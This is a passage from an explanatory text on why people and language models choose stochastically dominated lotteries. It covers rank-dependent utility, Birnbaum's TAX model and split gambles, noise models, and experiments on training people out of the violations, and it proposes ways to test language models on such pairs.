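These examples don't depend on the exact formula. If w(p) + w(q) is larger than w(p + q) for some probabilities p and q, a lottery that lists a $50 prize twice, once with probability p and once with probability q, scores higher than one that lists it once with probability p + q, although they are the same lottery. Lowering one of the first lottery's two prizes by a small enough amount leaves it dominated but still scoring higher. If w(p) + w(q) is smaller than w(p + q), raising one of the prizes by a small enough amount makes the first lottery dominate but still score lower. The only increasing weights that avoid both problems are the probabilities themselves.

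Kahneman and Tversky addressed this problem in prospect theory by assuming that people edit the options before evaluating them. One editing step merges branches with the same payoff, so that ten tickets worth $100 each become a sure $100. Another removes obviously dominated options, such as the lottery with prizes of $91 to $100. A chooser can also treat the smallest payoff as certain and apply a weight only to the extra amount. The even chance of $100 or $110 then scores 100 + 0.421 × 10, or about 104, so the chooser no longer makes the mistake.

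Editing can only remove the violations that the chooser notices. A lottery with a 0.1 chance of $50 and a 0.1 chance of $49 scores 18.4, while a 0.2 chance of $50 scores 13.0. The payoffs differ, so the chooser can't merge the branches and can avoid the first lottery only by noticing that it is dominated. That is easy here but may not be with several branches and awkward numbers. Tversky and Kahneman also mention scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, which fixes the ten-prize example but not this one, where the scores become 18.8 and 15.0.

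Editing also creates a new problem, because it can make choices circular. Suppose a third option offers an even chance of $0 or $300, which scores 126 with separate weights. The chooser prefers the ten-prize lottery (178) to this gamble, and this gamble to the sure $100. Editing doesn't change either choice, because neither involves dominance. But when the choice is between the ten-prize lottery and the sure $100, editing removes the lottery and the chooser takes the $100.

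### Weighting cumulative probabilities

John Quiggin proposed a better repair in 1982, which became known as rank-dependent utility. Instead of weighting the chance of each payoff, the chooser weights the chance of getting that payoff or more. The staircase shows how this works. For lottery A, with w as the weighting function, the score is

u(0) + w(0.8) × [u(50) − u(0)] + w(0.3) × [u(100) − u(50)],

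and for B the same sum has w(0.7) and w(0.2). A has at least as good a chance as B of reaching every step. As long as w is increasing, A therefore has at least as much weight on every step, and a dominated lottery can never score more. With utility equal to the payoff and the 1992 weights, A scores 46.3 and B scores 39.7.

Each payoff's weight is now the difference between two neighbouring cumulative weights. The weights in a lottery add up to 1, and splitting a branch into two with the same payoff divides its weight between them without changing the total. The ten-prize lottery scores 94.9, less than the sure $100. The lottery with prizes of $50 and $49 scores 12.96, just below the 13.04 for the plain 0.2 chance of $50.

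Tversky and Kahneman adopted this idea in 1992 for cumulative prospect theory, a new version of their theory that applies it separately to gains and losses. In the new version, dominance no longer depends on editing. But Tversky and Kahneman had concluded in 1986 that people obey dominance when it is transparent and often violate it when it isn't, and they acknowledged in 1992 that the cumulative theory can't explain those violations.

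A chooser that follows rank-dependent utility can distort probabilities a great deal without ever violating dominance. A model that shows no violations in a test may therefore still treat a 0.1 chance as if it were nearly twice as large.

### Transferring attention to the worse outcomes

Some theories are designed to allow violations of dominance. The best known is the transfer-of-attention-exchange model, or TAX, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum developed with colleagues. In this model, a lottery's value is a weighted average of its payoffs, and the worse payoffs get extra weight because people give them more attention. *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles* (Birnbaum, 2004) uses the following version for payoffs below $150.

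1. Give each branch a starting weight equal to its probability raised to the power 0.7.
2. Let n be the number of branches. Each branch passes a fraction 1/(n + 1) of its starting weight to every branch with a lower payoff.
3. Multiply each payoff by its final weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight.

The next table applies these steps to two gambles of Birnbaum's, which he calls I and J.

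| Gamble | Payoff | Probability | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $96 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| I | $14 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| I | $12 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| J | $96 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| J | $90 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| J | $12 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Gamble I dominates J because it has a better chance of paying at least $14 and of paying $96, and an equal chance of paying at least $12 or at least $90. But TAX values I at only 45.8 and J at 63.1, mostly because of the middle branch, which pays $14 in I and $90 in J. That branch has a probability of 0.05 in both gambles, but TAX gives it more than a quarter of the weight. Cumulative prospect theory, with Birnbaum's choice of parameters, gives I a slightly higher value than J, 42.2 compared with 41.9. In Birnbaum's experiments, most people chose J.

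TAX also predicts that splitting branches can prevent the violation. Splitting the $96 branch of I into branches with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05, and the $12 branch of J into two branches of 0.05, leaves both gambles unchanged but gives each four branches with the same four probabilities. TAX then gives 53.1 for I and 51.4 for J, so it now ranks the dominating gamble higher. The splits do not change the scores in cumulative prospect theory.

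A TAX chooser can violate dominance only when the two lotteries' branches differ in number or probability. If the lotteries have the same list of probabilities and one pays more on a single branch, the chooser always prefers that one, because raising one payoff can't lower the average. A test made up only of pairs such as a 0.3 chance of $50 against a 0.3 chance of $60 would therefore never detect this kind of chooser.

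Other theories also connect violations to splitting. *Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Salience Effects* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, 2015) attributes the violations to salience, the tendency of the most striking differences between two options to attract too much attention.

### Regret

In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, a person cares about what the rejected option would have paid. Whether this can lead them to pick a dominated lottery depends on how the payoffs of the two lotteries are matched, for example by what each lottery pays on the same roll of a die.

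| Die roll | X pays | Y pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $0 | $55 |
| 3 or 4 | $50 | $105 |
| 5 or 6 | $100 | $5 |

Regret theory can pick a dominated lottery. Suppose the roll of a die determines the payoffs of two lotteries. X pays $0, $50 or $100 with equal probability, and Y pays $5, $55 or $105, so Y stochastically dominates X. On a 5 or a 6, X pays $100 and Y pays $5, a difference of $95. In each of the other two cases, Y pays $55 more than X. Regret theory assumes that regret grows more than in proportion to the difference. If it grows with the square of the difference, the two cases in which Y is ahead count for 55² + 55² = 6,050 and the case in which X is ahead counts for 95² = 9,025, so the person chooses X.

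Someone who follows regret theory knows exactly what the lotteries pay but rejects the premise that it doesn't matter which of several equally likely states a payoff falls in. Their violation of stochastic dominance is therefore deliberate, which is unusual among the procedures here.

The violation disappears if each lottery has its own die. If Y were a second, independent copy of X, expected regret would be the same in both directions by symmetry, and the person would be indifferent. Y is at least as good as that copy at every rank, so replacing the copy with Y can only shift the comparison in Y's favour. The same argument works for any dominated pair, so regret can explain a violation only when the question ties both lotteries to the same events, or when the chooser imagines that it does. A tester can rule out regret as the explanation by stating that the draws are separate.

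### Simple rules

A chooser may also ignore most of the information about the lotteries and compare only their best payoffs, or only their worst. Neither rule ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, because the dominating lottery's best and worst payoffs are at least as high as the other's. But both rules can produce ties. Lotteries A and B both have a best payoff of $100 and a worst of $0, so a chooser who breaks ties at random picks B, the dominated lottery, half the time. Choosing the lottery with the better chance of the top payoff breaks this tie correctly.

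Choosing the lottery with the highest most likely payoff can also pick a dominated lottery. Suppose one lottery pays $0 with probability 0.4, $50 with probability 0.3 and $60 with probability 0.3, while another pays $0 with probability 0.45 and $50 with probability 0.55. The first dominates the second, but its most likely payoff is $0 and the second's is $50, so someone who uses this rule always takes the second.

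Counting attractive branches picks the dominated gamble J in Birnbaum's pair, since J has two large prizes and I has only one. In the split form each gamble has two, so the rule gives a tie. Averaging the listed payoffs without looking at the probabilities also picks J in the original form, where the averages are about $41 for I and $66 for J, but it picks I in the split form, where they are $54.50 and $52.50. This crude rule reverses its choice just as TAX does, so a tester can't tell from the reversal which of the two a model uses.

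Changing the probabilities can distinguish TAX from the simple average. Suppose the probabilities of the three branches become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 in I, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 in J, with the payoffs unchanged. I still dominates J. TAX now gives I a score of 19.0 and J a score of 24.5, so J's lead has shrunk from 17 to about 5.5, and a chooser that follows TAX with some noise should pick J less often. The simple average of each gamble's payoffs stays the same because it ignores the probabilities.

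People may switch between shortcuts when they choose between lotteries. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) fits twelve such rules to Choices13K, a dataset of online workers' choices in which Mullainathan and Rambachan found many violations of dominance. Each rule simplifies the two lotteries, for example by keeping only their most likely payoffs, and then picks whichever simplified lottery dominates. The final comparison respects dominance, so any violation must come from the simplification. The probability of using each rule depends on features of the pair, such as how hard the trade-off is.

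Seror's model predicted choice frequencies with a mean squared error of 0.0117. The error was 0.0222 for a neural network version of expected utility and 0.0114 for the best model in the comparison. Rules representing inattention had about half of the weight, and comparisons based on salience, regret and the most likely payoff had the largest shares of the rest. The good fit makes switching between rules a serious alternative to a single utility function, at least for people answering questions online, though it doesn't prove that anyone consciously follows these rules.

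### Noise

All the procedures so far give the same answer each time, apart from ties and switching. A random utility model gives each option a fixed score, adds random noise to each score and chooses the highest total. Even if the dominating lottery has the higher fixed score, the noise can lead the model to choose the dominated one.

The chance of a reversal depends on the gap between the scores. In the common logit version, a dominated lottery whose score is lower by d is chosen with probability

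1/(1 + e^(d/s)),

where s measures the amount of noise. Suppose the scores are expected values and s is $5. The gap between A and B is $10, so the chooser picks B about 12 per cent of the time. With a gap of $5 the violation rate is 27 per cent, and with a gap of $50 it is about 1 in 22,000.

These predictions are hard to believe when dominance is obvious. The same chooser would take a sure $99 over a sure $100 in 45 per cent of cases, because the gap is only $1. Blavatskyy makes this objection to the standard model in *Stronger Utility* (2011) and contrasts the model with an experiment by John Hey, in which 53 people violated dominance in only 24 of 1,590 choices, or 1.5 per cent. A model with enough noise to fit people's other choices predicts too many violations.

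Blavatskyy's solution is to cap the noise at the difference in score between two other lotteries. The upper one is the worst lottery that is at least as good as both options at every rank, and the lower one is the best lottery that both options match or beat at every rank. For example, lottery C pays $20 with probability 0.25 and $60 with probability 0.75, and lottery D pays $10 or $80 with equal probability. Neither dominates the other at first order. The upper lottery has an expected value of $60 and the lower one $35, so the noise can be as large as $25. C's expected value is only $5 higher than D's, so a risk-neutral chooser often picks D. But when A dominates B, the upper lottery is A and the lower one is B, so the noise can never exceed the difference in score between them, and the chooser always picks A.

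In practice Blavatskyy used normally distributed noise, which occasionally exceeds the limit, so his fitted model allows rare violations. When he combined both models with expected utility, his fitted the choices of 22 of Hey's 53 participants significantly better than the standard model, and nobody's significantly worse. His earlier model, in *A Model of Probabilistic Choice Satisfying First-Order Stochastic Dominance*, rules out violations completely and can describe real data only with an added "tremble", a small chance of choosing the wrong option through a lapse of attention. Loomes, Rodríguez-Puerta and Pinto-Prades (2014), in *Comment on “A Model of Probabilistic Choice Satisfying First-Order Stochastic Dominance”*, cited evidence from other experiments and urged caution about the claim that the earlier model fits better than existing ones.

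Hey's low violation rate also depends on the pairs he used. Birnbaum points out that the experiments with few violations tested pairs on which his own model also predicts that people choose correctly. These experiments are good evidence against large, indiscriminate noise but provide little evidence about pairs like I and J.

Ordinary noise causes fewer violations as the gap grows, while a tremble causes the same number at every gap. Blavatskyy's normal version is like a tremble in this way, because every dominated pair has the same small chance of exceeding the limit.

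Changing tastes cause no violations as long as the chooser applies the same utility function to both lotteries in a pair. Birnbaum notes that violations can occur if the chooser draws a new function for each lottery. The cautious square-root chooser values A as much as a sure $42.70, and the reckless chooser who squares payoffs values B as much as a sure $57. Someone who is cautious when valuing A and reckless when valuing B will therefore choose B. This can easily happen when the chooser values the two lotteries on separate occasions.

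When a language model answers with a single token, the tester can partly control the noise by setting the temperature. The software converts the model's raw scores for the possible answers into probabilities, using the logit formula when there are two answers, with the temperature in place of s. If the correct answer leads by 2 points, the violation rate is zero at temperature 0, 2 per cent at 0.5, 12 per cent at 1 and 27 per cent at 2. If the dominated answer leads by 2 points, the violation rate is 88 per cent at temperature 1 and rises to 100 per cent at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces violations caused by sampling and makes those caused by the scores more frequent. The formula no longer applies directly when a model reasons before answering, because the temperature then also affects every step of the reasoning.

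### Evidence that language models are not one ordering plus noise

Noise of this kind is a standard assumption in research on language models' preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (September 2026) tested it on seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Their test relies on a property of any random utility model in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. If such a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it must choose X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices.

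In the four tasks, the models compared the populations of American cities, the half-lives of radioactive isotopes and the funniness of jokes, and chose whom to sacrifice among people a runaway car might hit. None of the tasks involved lotteries. Each task had 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels, and answered each version several times.

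Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of the required frequencies, and compared this shortfall with those in 1,000 datasets simulated from the best-fitting model with a single ordering and independent noise. In nearly all cases the real shortfall was too large for noise to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained statistically significant when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed, but its size varied greatly. On a scale of choice probabilities from 0 to 1, the median excess was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

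Their explanation is that a model switches between several orderings, each internally consistent. They fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, plus a chance of answering at random. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1 to nearly 5, with DeepSeek-R1 14B at 4.9 on the car dilemmas. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. Its advantage was largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

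The evidence for several orderings is weaker than the evidence against independent noise. Chawla and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models. Several orderings also don't explain all of their results. For example, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for the car dilemmas, yet its choices there still departed significantly from one ordering with independent noise.

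The city task is the closest to a dominance test, because it has right answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the country, 41st. Two other orderings, which together had 41 per cent of the weight, placed it third. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8 per cent broke the rule, compared with 5.7 per cent of all triples. The errors were concentrated on particular cities rather than spread according to how close two populations were. If models make errors about lotteries in the same way, the violation rate will depend on which lotteries are in the test as well as on the gap between them.

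Switching between orderings that all respect dominance can't cause a violation. The study gives testers a check that needs no assumption about how the model scores lotteries. The tester chooses three lotteries, where the first dominates the second and the second dominates the third. If the violation rate is 20 per cent between the first and second and 10 per cent between the second and third, independent noise can produce violations in at most 10 per cent of choices between the first and third. A clearly higher rate means that something else is causing violations.

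### How to tell the causes apart

The table shows how five changes to a test are expected to affect the violation rate. "Separate weighting" includes TAX, which also gives each branch a weight that can change when the branch is split.

| Cause | Larger gap between the lotteries | Split form | Options in reverse order | Lower temperature | Added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Falls steadily (no change for trembles) | Little change | No change | Falls, if sampling causes the noise | Usually falls |
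| Position bias | Falls, unless the model ignores the content | No change | Changes sharply | Moves towards 0 or 100 per cent in each order | Falls if the model compares the payoffs |
| Misreading | No regular effect | May rise, with more numbers to read | Little change | Little change if the model repeats the same misreading | Falls if the model copies the numbers correctly |
| Separate weighting | Falls only if the gap outweighs the distorted weights | Can rise or fall sharply | No change | Moves towards 0 or 100 per cent on each pair | Falls if the model calculates with the true probabilities |
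| Simple rule | Depends on the feature that the rule uses | Changes if the rule counts or averages branches | No change, except in ties | Little change | Falls only if the model abandons the rule |

In the split-form test, the direction of the change depends on which branch the tester splits. Under TAX, splitting the best branch usually makes a lottery look better, and splitting the worst makes it look worse. If the tester splits branches at random, these effects may cancel out, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the format does not affect the AI's choices. It is better to start with pairs for which the theory makes a definite prediction, such as Birnbaum's, and to report each format separately.

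Adding reasoning is the least specific of the five changes. It can correct a misreading, replace distorted weights with a calculation, and draw the model's attention away from the labels, so a drop in violations is consistent with almost every row. An unchanged violation rate is more informative if the reasoning is visible, because the text may show that the model copied the numbers correctly and then compared only the largest prizes. However, the written steps aren't always the ones that determined the answer.

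A low violation rate doesn't show which of the five causes produced it. A rate of 10 per cent could come from noise on every pair, from a model that answers "A" automatically a fifth of the time, from misreading one pair in ten, or from a weighting rule or shortcut that fails on a tenth of the pairs. A rate well above 50 per cent, with both orders equally represented, rules out position bias and noise around correct scores, but it can still come from separate weighting, simple rules or consistent misreading, such as treating prizes as losses. A rate of zero doesn't identify the procedure either. Expected utility and rank-dependent utility both produce it, and on a pair like A and B, so does choosing the lottery with the better chance of the top prize.

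## Split gambles that lead most people to the dominated option

When people choose between Birnbaum's gambles I and J, well over half typically choose the dominated one. His method for constructing the pair also works with other payoffs and probabilities.

### Birnbaum's recipe

The recipe starts from a root gamble with two payoffs, here a 0.10 chance of $12 and a 0.90 chance of $96.

1. To make a better gamble, split the $12 branch into two branches of 0.05 and raise one of them to $14. The result is I, which pays $12 or $14 with probability 0.05 each and $96 with probability 0.90.
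2. To make a worse gamble, go back to the root, split the $96 branch into branches of 0.85 and 0.05, and lower the smaller one to $90. The result is J, which pays $12 with probability 0.10, $90 with probability 0.05 and $96 with probability 0.85.

The next table gives the probability that each gamble pays a certain amount or less, and the expected values.

| Amount | I | Root | J |
|---|---|---|---|
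| $12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| $96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | $87.70 | $87.60 | $87.30 |

I dominates the root and the root dominates J, so I dominates J. With 20 numbered tickets, the two gambles can pay the same on 18, while I pays $6 more on one ticket and $2 more on another. That extra $8 over 20 tickets makes I's expected value 40 cents higher.

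Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) show in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories* that anyone who deliberately chooses J must violate at least one of three principles: raising a payoff improves a gamble, merging two branches with the same payoff makes no difference, and preferences are transitive.

The split form helps to show which principle people violate. On each of its four branches, gamble I pays at least as much as gamble J, so choosing I requires only the first principle. If people choose J in the original form but I in the split form, they are probably violating the second principle, about merging.

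### How many people choose the dominated gamble

Birnbaum and Navarrete gave 100 undergraduates four pairs built with the recipe, among more than 100 other choices. The dominating gamble was on the left in two pairs and on the right in the other two. In each of three pairs, 73 per cent of the students chose the dominated gamble, and in the fourth 61 per cent did, for an average of 70 per cent.

The students also stated how much they would pay to get their preferred gamble instead of the other. On average, they would have paid $7.98 to get the dominated gamble, although its expected value was 15 to 40 cents lower.

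Forty-one students violated dominance in all four pairs, and nine violated it in none. If every student had violated it with the same probability of 0.7, only about 24 would have done so in all four pairs and about one in none. Some people are evidently much more prone to the mistake than others.

Carelessness can't explain much of this. The booklet contained 12 easier dominance problems, in which one gamble had a higher payoff or a better chance of it, and the same students got only 4 per cent of them wrong. Birnbaum and Navarrete excluded anyone with more than two mistakes on these problems, which might have distorted the sample. But they also tested 38 other students without the easy problems or any exclusions, and the violation rate was 67 per cent.

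The main study did not include the split form. Birnbaum tested it in a follow-up with 31 undergraduates, who had a chance to play one of their chosen gambles for prizes of up to $220. Twenty-three chose J in the original form, but only two of them did in the split form. The other 21 switched to I, and nobody switched from I to J.

### A disagreement about training

If people choose J because they don't notice that it is dominated, it should be possible to teach them to notice. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum disagreed about this and tested it together in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (2025). Some of them expected that practice in splitting gambles would greatly reduce the violations. Birnbaum thought that effective training might take a graduate-level course.

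His view came from earlier data on education. His 1999 paper, *Testing Critical Properties of Decision Making on the Internet*, compared 1,224 internet participants with 124 undergraduates and found fewer violations among the better educated. The violation rates were about 70 per cent for people who had finished high school, 60 per cent for those with a bachelor's degree and 50 per cent for those with a PhD. Even PhDs who had read an article or book on decision-making chose the dominated gamble 42 per cent of the time.

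The three did not predict the size of the effect, but they agreed beforehand that the training would be impressive if it brought the violation rate on a similar but different pair significantly below 50 per cent, closer to the rate for the split form.

The first experiment recruited 1,309 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The gambles appeared as rows of lottery tickets with prizes in pounds. A third of the participants made a single choice in the split form. The others made a choice, went through training and then chose again. In the training, they were told to compare the two gambles ticket by ticket and had to switch the display between the original and split forms at least six times.

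One training group saw I and J throughout. The other began and trained with a second pair of the same kind, with 25 tickets and a top prize of £98, then chose between I and J. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also recorded a choice each participant made during training. The table shows the violation rates for the 1,072 people who remained after the planned exclusions. The last two columns are calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

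| Group | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and J throughout | 68% | 29% | 55% |
| Trained on the second pair, then I and J | 71% | 36% | 63% |
| Split form, no training | 18% | – | – |

The middle column shows that about two thirds of the trained participants chose correctly when the split form was available. Of the 302 people who chose the dominated gamble before the training and the dominating one during it, 177 went back to the dominated gamble immediately afterwards. Many people could apparently follow the comparison while it was displayed, or at least give the answer the training pointed to, but did not make the comparison themselves once the display was gone.

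### Five other explanations

The first experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement might have come from practice. A second experiment, with 1,998 people recruited through the platform Prolific, tested this and four other explanations.

In a control group that waited 20 seconds instead of training, the violation rate barely changed, from 65 to 66 per cent, while in the matching trained group it fell from 70 to 59 per cent. Training reduced violations by about 11 percentage points compared with practice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 17.9).

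A fall in the violation rate could also reflect a change in random errors. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues repeated the choices so that they could apply the true-and-error model, which separates stable preferences from random errors. They estimated that 63 per cent of the trained participants truly preferred J, compared with 72 per cent of the control group. For the second pair, the estimates were 59 and 74 per cent. So the training changed some preferences, but most people in both groups still truly preferred the dominated gamble.

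The violations also did not come from indifferent people being forced to pick a gamble. When participants could say that they were indifferent between I and J, only 17 of 401 did so before the training and six after it. Loyalty to an earlier choice also explains little. Participants who made no choice before the training violated dominance 56 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the 59 per cent for those who did.

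The last explanation was that people know J is worse and like it anyway. The researchers asked one group which gamble they preferred and which was more likely to yield a better outcome. Nearly everyone gave the same answer to both questions, and 196 of 395 people named J every time, before and after the training. This suggests a mistaken belief rather than an unusual taste, but some participants may have taken "more likely to yield a better outcome" to mean "better overall". The researchers also asked the second question about a pair in which one gamble paid more on most tickets but had the lower expected value. Only 51 per cent identified the gamble that was more likely to pay more before the training, and 39 per cent did afterwards.

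The clearest evidence about merging comes from a choice between gamble I and its split form, which give each payoff the same total probability. Before training, 214 of 401 people preferred the split form, 55 preferred the original and 132 were indifferent, according to the counts in the appendix. Birnbaum's attention-exchange model, TAX, predicts this preference because splitting the $96 branch gives that payoff more weight.

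Across both experiments, violation rates after training ranged from 53 to 63 per cent, so the training never met the standard the three researchers had agreed on. They concluded that its effect was real but small, and that the violations were more robust than some of them had expected. Longer training might reduce violations more. In the first experiment, each extra switch between the two displays was associated with a violation rate 1.8 percentage points lower, though this may be because more careful people switched more often. The incentives were also weak, since only one participant in the second experiment could win a prize. But the 31 undergraduates in Birnbaum's earlier follow-up had a better chance of winning real money and violated dominance no less often.

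### Why most dominance tests find fewer violations

In most other experiments, people choose the dominated lottery far less often. In *Violations of first order stochastic dominance*, Williams reports that rates in earlier studies ranged from under 10 per cent to around 50 per cent, depending on the complexity of the lotteries, the task and the setting. John Hey's participants violated dominance in only 1.5 per cent of choices.

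We would expect low rates if the difficulty of a choice comes from its trade-offs. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) develops a model in which two options are hard to compare when each is better in some respects, for example when one lottery has a larger prize and the other a better chance of winning. How easily people compare them depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. Comparison is easiest when one option dominates, because there are no trade-offs.

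Their data support the model well for choices in general. Participants were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on repeated questions with the most complex trade-offs than on those with the least complex. The model also explained over 90 per cent of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries.

I and J are hard for this theory to explain. Shubatt and Yang's model adds noise to people's choices between two options but does not bias them towards the worse one, so at most half of the choices should be wrong. In the split form, the branches line up and show that choosing between I and J involves no trade-offs. In the original form, people seem to see a trade-off that isn't there, with J offering $90 where I offers $14, and I offering slightly better chances of avoiding $12 and of winning $96. How a lottery is split can therefore matter as much as the chances it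 offers. Other changes in presentation matter less. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues report that earlier experiments with text, pie charts, bar charts and lists found only minimal differences, whereas splitting had a large effect.

Pairs like I and J are also rare. With the parameters that Birnbaum uses, TAX predicts a violation in fewer than two of every 10,000 pairs of random gambles. A tester who draws 1,000 random pairs will probably not get any such pair.

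### When a split creates a new payoff

In Birnbaum's explanation, splitting a branch changes a lottery's value even if the payoffs stay the same. A 2020 experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger found something different. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) describes its design. The basic lottery paid $30 with probability 0.4 and $20 with probability 0.6. Other versions split the $20 branch into two equally likely branches, one paying slightly less than $20 and the other slightly more. Participants stated their certainty equivalent for each lottery, which is the sure amount they valued as much as the lottery.

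Replacing $20 with $19.50 and $20.50 lowered the average certainty equivalent by 47 cents, with a standard error of 11 cents. Dong and Mononen calculate that expected utility theory accounts for less than one cent of this. Moving the two payoffs further apart, up to $17 and $23, had little additional effect. Splitting the higher prize had a similar but smaller effect.

But when Bernheim and Sprenger listed the $20 branch twice without changing the payoff, the certainty equivalents stayed essentially the same. This is hard to reconcile with TAX. With the usual parameters, it predicts a value of $22.86 for the lottery with two branches and $21.90 with three. Participants seem to have disliked the extra possible payoff rather than the extra line to read.

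Dong and Mononen's model describes such a dislike as a penalty that depends on the probabilities, or just on the number of different payoffs. The model cannot explain why people choose J. Gambles I and J both have three different payoffs, so a penalty based on that number is the same for both, and the model still ranks I above J. If the penalty rises as the probabilities become more even, J has the larger penalty, because its probabilities are slightly more even.

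Aversion to extra payoffs could still cause a different kind of violation. Suppose half of the $20 branch in the basic lottery pays $20.10 instead. The new lottery dominates the old one and has an expected value 3 cents higher, but someone who would give up 47 cents to avoid a third payoff prefers the old one. Dong and Mononen also cite evidence of demand in the options market for two-outcome bets even when cheaper, dominating alternatives are available. A thorough test should include both kinds of pair, since a chooser could fail one kind and pass the other.

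### What the pairs could reveal about a language model

No published test of Birnbaum's gambles on a language model appears to exist as of October 2026. Such a test could help distinguish a model that calculates expected values, which would choose I because it is worth 40 cents more on average, from one that gives the answer most people would give, which would choose J. On ordinary dominance problems, both would usually choose correctly.

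The split form makes the test sharper. The next table shows how often four systems would choose J if each form appeared equally often in both orders.

| System | Original form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates expected values exactly | 0% | 0% |
| Calculates expected values with logit noise of $5 | 48% | 48% |
| Always gives the same label | 50% | 50% |
| Matches the untrained participants of 2025 | 68% | 18% |

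A difference of 40 cents is so small that even moderate noise brings the violation rate close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the rate were near 50 per cent in both forms, the tester could therefore infer little about the cause and would need pairs with larger gaps. A high rate in the original form and a low one in the split form would be much more informative.

Results on simpler gambles suggest that some recent models would pass this test. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave several models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99 per cent of trials when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and in 3 per cent when it was lower. The figures were 84 and 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83 and 54 per cent for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. These choices don't involve dominance, so a cautious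 or reckless chooser could reasonably depart from expected value. They also require less arithmetic than choices between two gambles with three branches each.

A correct answer on I and J might come from memory, since the page *Birnbaum & Navarrete Supplemental Files* (Birnbaum, 1998) has offered the complete booklet and the students' choices for free download since 1998. The recipe makes it easy to write new questions. For example, a root gamble that pays $9 with probability 0.12 and $74 with probability 0.88 can produce this pair:

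| Gamble | Low payoff | Middle payoff | High payoff | Expected value | TAX value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominating | $9 (0.06) | $11 (0.06) | $74 (0.88) | $66.32 | $34.46 |
| Dominated | $9 (0.12) | $69 (0.05) | $74 (0.83) | $65.95 | $47.48 |

A model might choose J because it imitates people or because it averages the listed payoffs. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a design that could help distinguish the two. Before the models consider a set of coin-toss lotteries, they read how most people chose in an earlier experiment with either 43 or 10,583 participants. Depending on the prompt, those people either avoided losses or accepted most of the lotteries. A tester could similarly tell a model that most people chose I, or that most chose J. A model that follows the reported majority is responding to other people's choices, while one that averages the payoffs should pick J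 either way.

Testing a model before and after the fine-tuning that turns it into a chat assistant could also help show where dominance violations come from. Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in the chat and instruct versions of the Llama models, but not in any base version, which lacks this fine-tuning. If dominance violations followed the same pattern, the fine-tuning would be a more likely source of them than the human text the base model learned from.

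## GPT dividing a budget between two risky assets

In a budget task, the chooser builds a lottery rather than picking one of two finished lotteries, as Birnbaum's participants did. The chooser divides a fixed budget between two assets at stated prices, which change from round to round. Each unit of the first asset pays $1 only if a coin lands heads, and each unit of the second pays $1 only if it lands tails. Economists have given people this task since at least 2007, and in 2023 a group of them gave it to GPT.

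### Why buying more of the dearer asset is a mistake

Suppose the budget is 100, the first asset costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2. The chooser spends the whole budget on 20 units of the first and 40 of the second, written (20, 40), which pays $20 or $40 with equal probability. Swapping the amounts to (40, 20) gives the same lottery, because the two outcomes are equally likely, but costs only 40 + 40 = 80. Spending the remaining 20 on the first asset gives (60, 20), which pays $60 or $20 and dominates the original choice.

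The same trick works at any pair of unequal prices. Let the cheaper asset cost p and the dearer one q, and suppose the chooser buys x units of the cheaper asset and a larger amount y of the dearer one. Swapping the amounts saves

(y − x)(q − p),

which is positive, and the chooser can spend the saving on more of either asset. So any bundle with more of the dearer asset is dominated.

Any bundle with at least as much of the cheaper asset as of the other is defensible. At prices 1 and 2, these bundles range from 33⅓ units of each, which pays the same on heads and tails, to (100, 0), which a risk-neutral chooser takes. Someone with logarithmic utility spends half the budget on each asset and gets (50, 25). Moving toward (100, 0) raises the larger payoff and lowers the smaller one, so the best bundle depends on the chooser's attitude to risk.

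The dominated bundles fill the last third of the line in this example, so someone who picked points on it at random would violate dominance a third of the time. In general the share is p/(p + q), which falls to a fifth at prices 1 and 4. Guessing would therefore violate dominance less than 50 per cent of the time, at a rate that depends on the prices, whereas in a test with two options it would do so 50 per cent of the time.

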